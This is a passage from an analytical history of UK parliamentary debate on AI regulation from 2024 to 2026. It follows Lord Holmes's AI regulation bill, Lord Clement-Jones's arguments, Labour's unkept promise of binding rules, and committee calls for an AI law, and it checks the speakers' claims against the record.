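Lord Empey welcomed the listed activities individually but thought Britain was giving up the international lead that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had sought, while the EU had "set out its stall". Camrose disagreed that the government had lost momentum and pointed to the AI summit it was about to co-host in Seoul. He preferred to wait for laws aimed at specific risks rather than pass "blanket legislation". Clement-Jones's committee had also used the word "blanket" in 2018.

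Holmes thought ministers were already moving towards regulation, and hinted at a change in Downing Street. He had some basis for this. The law firm Kennedys, in *The future of UK AI regulation*, cited an April *Financial Times* report that officials were exploring rules for the most powerful models. Such rules would not have addressed most of Clement-Jones's concerns about ordinary uses of AI.

Clement-Jones did not speak at third reading. Only four peers did, and the House expects remarks at that stage to be brief. Holmes thanked the Liberal Democrat and Labour front benches for backing the bill's principles, so there is no reason to think Clement-Jones had changed his mind.

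### Labour's promise

Labour made its strongest commitment at third reading, when Lord Leong said that a Labour government "would urgently introduce binding regulation" and set up a regulatory innovation office for AI. Twycross had told the House in March that Labour would "act decisively and not delay". She said the party would require safety reports from companies developing the most advanced AI. She also said developers should have to seek permission to use copyright work and pay for it.

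Labour had firmly promised to regulate AI, but not to pass Holmes's bill. Leong said the purpose, form and extent of regulation needed further debate, and Labour supported only the bill's principles. Labour's proposed office also had a different role from the bill's AI Authority. Twycross said the office would give regulators strategic direction and set targets for how quickly they approved new products, while Leong stressed faster decisions and innovation. Neither said it would look for uses of AI that no regulator covered, as the AI Authority would. Clement-Jones could reasonably expect a Labour government to legislate, but not necessarily to adopt the cross-sector rules he wanted.

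### How the bill fell

The Lords passed the bill on 10 May and sent it to the Commons, which took no recorded step on it. Under a Commons standing order reproduced by UK Parliament, a bill from the Lords gets its first reading when an MP tells the clerks that he or she will take charge of it. There is no sign that any MP did. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024), last updated on 29 May, lists only the Lords text of November 2023. The tracker Westminster Brief, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* marks the Commons stages as "Not yet reached".

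Sunak called a general election on 22 May, less than two weeks after third reading. The parliamentary session ended on 24 May, ahead of polling day on 4 July, according to UK Parliament. Private Members' Bills fall if they have not become law by the end of the session, so Holmes's bill lapsed on 24 May without MPs having debated or rejected it.

UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills in the 2023-24 session* (2024) records that five other Private Members' Bills, including one on pet abduction, became law that same day. Those bills had already passed the Commons and only needed to finish in the Lords, while Holmes's bill still had to go through every Commons stage.

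The general election ended the bill, which Holmes said in *Proposed AI Bill scuppered by general election* had been "teed up" for the Commons. His account overstates the bill's prospects, since the government opposed it and it had no recorded sponsor among MPs. Even without the election, it would almost certainly have failed later in the session.

The election also stopped the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, so the weaker rights over automated decisions that Clement-Jones had criticised did not become law at that point. The Conservatives lost office before introducing the duty on regulators that Camrose had anticipated. Holmes planned to enter his bill in the ballot for the new session, hoping it would again be among the 25 that peers could introduce first.

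## The 2025 bill and Clement-Jones's case to the Labour government

Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025, eight months after Labour won the general election. He said it had been urgent in 2023 and was "even more urgent now", according to LBC's *Government urged to bring forward AI regulations which put ‘humans at heart’* (2025). A government spokesperson replied that ministers remained committed to AI legislation and would hold a public consultation "in due course".

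The bill had its first reading that day, a formality without debate, and UK Parliament lists no later stage. Clement-Jones had no second reading to speak at, so he made his case to Labour ministers in questions and general debates.

Like the first bill, the 2025 bill lapsed at the end of its session, which ran from 2024 to 2026. A new session opened with the King's Speech in May 2026. Holmes still campaigns for the bill but does not appear to have introduced it a third time.

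In September 2024, during the same session, Clement-Jones introduced a bill of his own, the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill. It would have required public bodies to assess the impact of such systems, publish information about them and give people an independent way to dispute decisions. It covered public bodies, whereas Holmes's clause on AI officers applied only to businesses. Clement-Jones's bill would have given a remedy to a job applicant rejected by a council's software, but not to one rejected by a private employer's. The Lords gave it a second reading in December 2024, but it did not become law before the session ended.

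### Waiting for a consultation

Labour planned a narrower law than Holmes wanted. On 29 April 2025, Holmes asked whether the government would introduce cross-sector legislation that year. Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, said the planned law would cover artificial general intelligence and "new, cutting-edge AI", but not anything existing regulators could handle (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He said a consultation would start later in the year. Recruitment software would have stayed with the existing regulators, although none of them is responsible for recruitment.

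Clement-Jones asked Vallance about the Paris AI summit that February, where Britain had declined to sign a declaration that sixty other countries supported. Its aims included making AI open, inclusive, transparent and safe. He asked how confident peers could be that a British bill would require those qualities, and whether the government was going backwards. Vallance said it was not, and cited the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

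Britain's refusal to sign the declaration was weak evidence of what a future bill would contain. According to LBC, the government said it objected because the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. Signing it would not have bound any company.

Ministers had still not published the consultation by 21 July. Clement-Jones quoted the technology secretary, who had said in February that hackers and fraudsters were already using AI and that the harms were "happening right now", and asked why the government was not treating regulation as more urgent. Vallance agreed that it was urgent and said Parliament was already acting through other legislation, including the Online Safety Act and the Data (Use and Access) Act. But he thought it "would be very wrong to try to rush" a wider AI bill, according to Parallel Parliament.

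Vallance had a point about other legislation, because laws aimed at one kind of harm can be passed sooner than a general law. The Lords had used the Data (Use and Access) Act, for example, to create sexual deepfake offences. His caution about rushing was less persuasive, because at that stage the government was only being asked to consult, which would not have committed ministers to any particular law.

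In the same exchange, Holmes asked where people could seek redress if AI rejected them for a job. Vallance mentioned work across departments on the "impact on jobs", which is a different issue from redress.

By 17 November, Baroness Lloyd of Effra was answering for the government, and she would not give a date for a consultation or a bill. Clement-Jones declared that he chaired the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for writers, and advised DLA Piper. Peers were due to meet two secretaries of state the next day to discuss AI and copyright. He said such discussions would be meaningless without a bill in 2026, and suggested that failing to introduce one would show the influence of big technology companies. Lloyd thought it premature to decide on legislation before the discussions had finished, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*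 (2025).

Clement-Jones gave no evidence of that influence, and ministers openly stated another motive. When Lord Ranger of Northwood said that the EU's AI Act was deterring investment, Lloyd told him he had made "an extremely good point" about Britain's approach.

### A new argument about superintelligence

In January 2026, Clement-Jones extended his case to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field. On 26 January, he quoted Labour's manifesto promise of "binding regulation" on companies developing the most powerful models. He asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence seriously when they had not even published a consultation. Lloyd replied that existing regulators already covered most AI systems.

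Three days later, he argued that this approach would fail because ministers were regulating how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. Once a system was more intelligent than its regulator, he said, people would already have lost the ability to control it. He had joined a campaign for international "red lines", including a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree on how to do it safely and the public strongly supports it. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Safety* (2026) collects these speeches.

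He cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a precedent, saying that every country had signed it within two years. In fact, the last country did not ratify it until 2009.

This argument supports rules for AI developers much better than it supports Holmes's bill, which gave the AI Authority no clear power to stop a company from training a dangerous model. The rules Labour promised in its manifesto would have been closer to what Clement-Jones was now asking for.

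### The debate of 4 June 2026

Holmes secured a one-hour debate on his question about the case for cross-sector regulation. Peers held it on 4 June 2026 in Grand Committee, which meets away from the main chamber. The official record has the heading "AI Regulation Bill", but the debate was not a stage of any bill.

Clement-Jones praised Holmes's "consistent advocacy". According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he said the Ada Lovelace Institute had found that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. He added that 48% reject lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries.

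The 89% figure suggests that people want someone in charge of AI. Holmes uses the same figure to support his bill in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, but it is weaker evidence for the bill, because the AI Authority would have had no clear enforcement powers. The 48% figure is not a majority, so it does not show that most people would accept stricter rules than other countries have.

#### The manifesto commitment

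Clement-Jones accused Labour of abandoning a manifesto commitment "without explanation". Labour had promised binding regulation in 2024 and repeated the promise in that year's King's Speech, but the King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, complained about the same thing.

Clement-Jones then overstated Labour's commitment when he said ministers had "the mandate and their own manifesto" and asked why they would not introduce a cross-sector framework. The manifesto had promised rules only for developers of the most powerful models, as he had accurately said in January. Labour could have kept that promise in full without helping a job applicant rejected by a simple shortlisting program. But ministers had added to the confusion. Vallance had said in April that an AI bill would leave existing uses to existing regulators, then in July 2025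 spoke of "an AI Bill that would go across".

He was also right that the government had not explained its change of approach. Near the end of the debate, Lord Harper, a Conservative, pressed Lloyd for a reason. She answered that AI has many applications and that regulators understand their own sectors. That is a reason not to have cross-sector rules on how people use AI, but it does not explain why Labour dropped its rules for the most powerful models, whose risks can arise during development, before any sector's regulator is involved.

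#### Sandboxes and changes to the law

The government did have a bill that would affect AI, the regulating for growth bill, which would create powers for sandboxes across the economy. Clement-Jones said that, according to the government's briefing notes, ministers could permanently disapply a law after a successful trial. He warned of a "Henry VIII power grab". Henry VIII powers let ministers change Acts of Parliament through regulations.

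Clement-Jones had praised the sandboxes in Holmes's bill in 2024. His concern now was what would happen after the testing, not the testing itself. For example, ministers might suspend a safety rule so a company could test a driverless vehicle, and then remove the rule for everyone without a new Act. Lloyd said that some laws assumed people would always be in vehicles or crewing vessels, and might need to change. She did not say how much control Parliament would have over the changes.

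The concern was reasonable, but Clement-Jones acknowledged that the government had not yet published the text of its own bill. Holmes's bill, which he supported, would also have let ministers rewrite much of it by regulation.

#### Competition and copyright

Clement-Jones cited competition law as evidence that existing frameworks were not enough. The Competition and Markets Authority had imposed a conduct requirement on Google, but he said Amazon's cloud business remained unregulated after years of investigation. Lord Black of Brentwood, a Conservative who chairs the News Media Association, argued that the Google case showed proportionate regulation would not drive technology companies away, since the company had just promised publishers more control over their work. He wanted ministers to start by enforcing existing laws. A slow competition investigation is a reason to improve enforcement,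 but it does not by itself show that Britain needs a cross-sector AI law.

On copyright, Clement-Jones said that content providers and AI developers had already made 274 commercial licensing agreements. These agreements show that licensing is possible, but not that it works for an individual illustrator with little bargaining power. He complained that the government had sidelined even a requirement for web crawlers, the programs that collect online material, to identify themselves. Lloyd said she feared she would not "do justice to" copyright and was about to sit down when Harper pointed out that seven minutes remained.

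### Lloyd's defence of existing regulators

Lloyd argued that a regulator that knows a market is best placed to judge what AI changes there. The government had written to 19 regulators in January 2026 to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI. It was also funding trials and new skills. The medicines regulator, for instance, was developing an AI tool to analyse how drugs interact in heart patients.

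She also questioned how much consistency matters. Regulators have different legal duties, such as protecting consumers or, in energy, reducing carbon emissions, so they may have good reason to treat the same technology differently. This is a sensible objection to identical rules everywhere, but neither Holmes nor Clement-Jones wanted to abolish sector regulators, and Clement-Jones had asked for extra rules in fields such as finance.

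Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd gave a better argument for common principles than Clement-Jones did. He said that lawyers and other professionals using AI face the same problems with confidentiality, bias, transparency and copyright. He wanted one set of principles, adjusted for each sector where necessary. In 2024, he had liked Holmes's bill partly because it avoided a large new regulator, but he now preferred a single regulator.

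Holmes asked Lloyd what happens in a field with no competent regulator. She replied by describing how a regulator would balance its duties, which assumes that a regulator exists. Camrose had also failed to answer the question in 2024.

### Conservative objections to a single regulator

Harper, Lord Markham and Lord Young of Acton opposed a single AI regulator. Under the short law Harper proposed instead, existing regulators would have balanced the principles against their duties on growth and innovation. He wanted it quickly and did not want people still discussing it seven years later, as he said had happened with the Online Safety Act. His law would have been stronger than Holmes's bill in one respect, because the bill required only the AI Authority to have regard to its principles. But Harper's law would not have helped people in fields without a regulator.

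Markham, who spoke for the Conservative front bench, thought no single regulator could cover fields as different as health, defence and the media. That is a good argument against replacing the existing regulators, but Holmes's Authority would have worked alongside them. Markham also called AI "a winner-takes-all world" and compared countries that restrict themselves to the Aztecs, whom a smaller but better-equipped Spanish army defeated. The comparison may be relevant to weapons, but it has little to do with whether an employer should tell applicants that software is assessing them.

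Young said that companies already have a commercial reason to make AI safe, and gave the example of Anthropic, which had referred its Mythos model to the AI Security Institute for testing. Anthropic had also chosen not to release the model to the public because of its dangerous capabilities, but Watson feared that a company more interested in profit might be less careful. Young gave no reason to expect every other company to behave as Anthropic did.

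Young preferred international rules, written into trade agreements and developed first with the United States. He wanted to base them on the principles of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Clement-Jones wanted British legislation as well as international standards.

Six weeks later, on 16 July, a peer asked whether Britain would follow Australia and adopt mandatory standards for AI. The transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) omits speakers' names, but this peer declared the same advisory role at DLA Piper as Clement-Jones, so it was almost certainly him. He said nine in ten of the British public wanted such standards, although the survey result he had cited in June was about a regulator. The minister did not comment on Australia and said it was right to regulate AI according to context. She later said the government would "always look at" whether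 the law had gaps and act if necessary.

### The Joint Committee's call for an AI law

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it found that no single body coordinated regulation and that gaps left people without redress. It also thought the law gave large developers too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm.

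In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed banning some uses of AI and requiring prior approval for other, high-risk uses. Low-risk systems would have fewer obligations. An independent regulator would set codes of practice, monitor harms, punish wrongdoing and give people one place to raise concerns.

These proposals were closer to what Clement-Jones had asked for in March 2024 than Holmes's bill was. They graded obligations by risk, applied to both developers and users, and covered public authorities. They would also do more for the rejected job applicant. If software significantly affected her application, someone would have to tell her, and she could take her concerns to a regulator that could impose sanctions.

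The government had two months to respond. Its reply was due on 14 November, but it had not published one by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

### Policy under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026 and gave AI more prominence in government. Kanishka Narayan, already the minister for AI, was promoted and began attending Cabinet. But in October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers had struggled to agree on how far regulation should go.

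The government concentrated on the most powerful systems. That month, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament agreed, the clause could deliver part of what Labour had promised in 2024, but it would not create the cross-sector rules Clement-Jones wanted.

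More than seventy MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a more drastic proposal, a ban on superintelligence put forward by Alex Sobel, the MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The government rejected the ban, saying it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found in November that Britain still had large gaps in its law on advanced AI. These included the lack of statutory powers to access models, and problems in incident reporting, liability and redress. On 30 November, Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

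He was asking for an international agreement, and a week later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against Britain legislating alone. Reynolds told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). This is a serious objection to strict rules for foreign developers, who could withhold their models from Britain, but a much weaker one to rules for British employers, police forces and councils that use AI.
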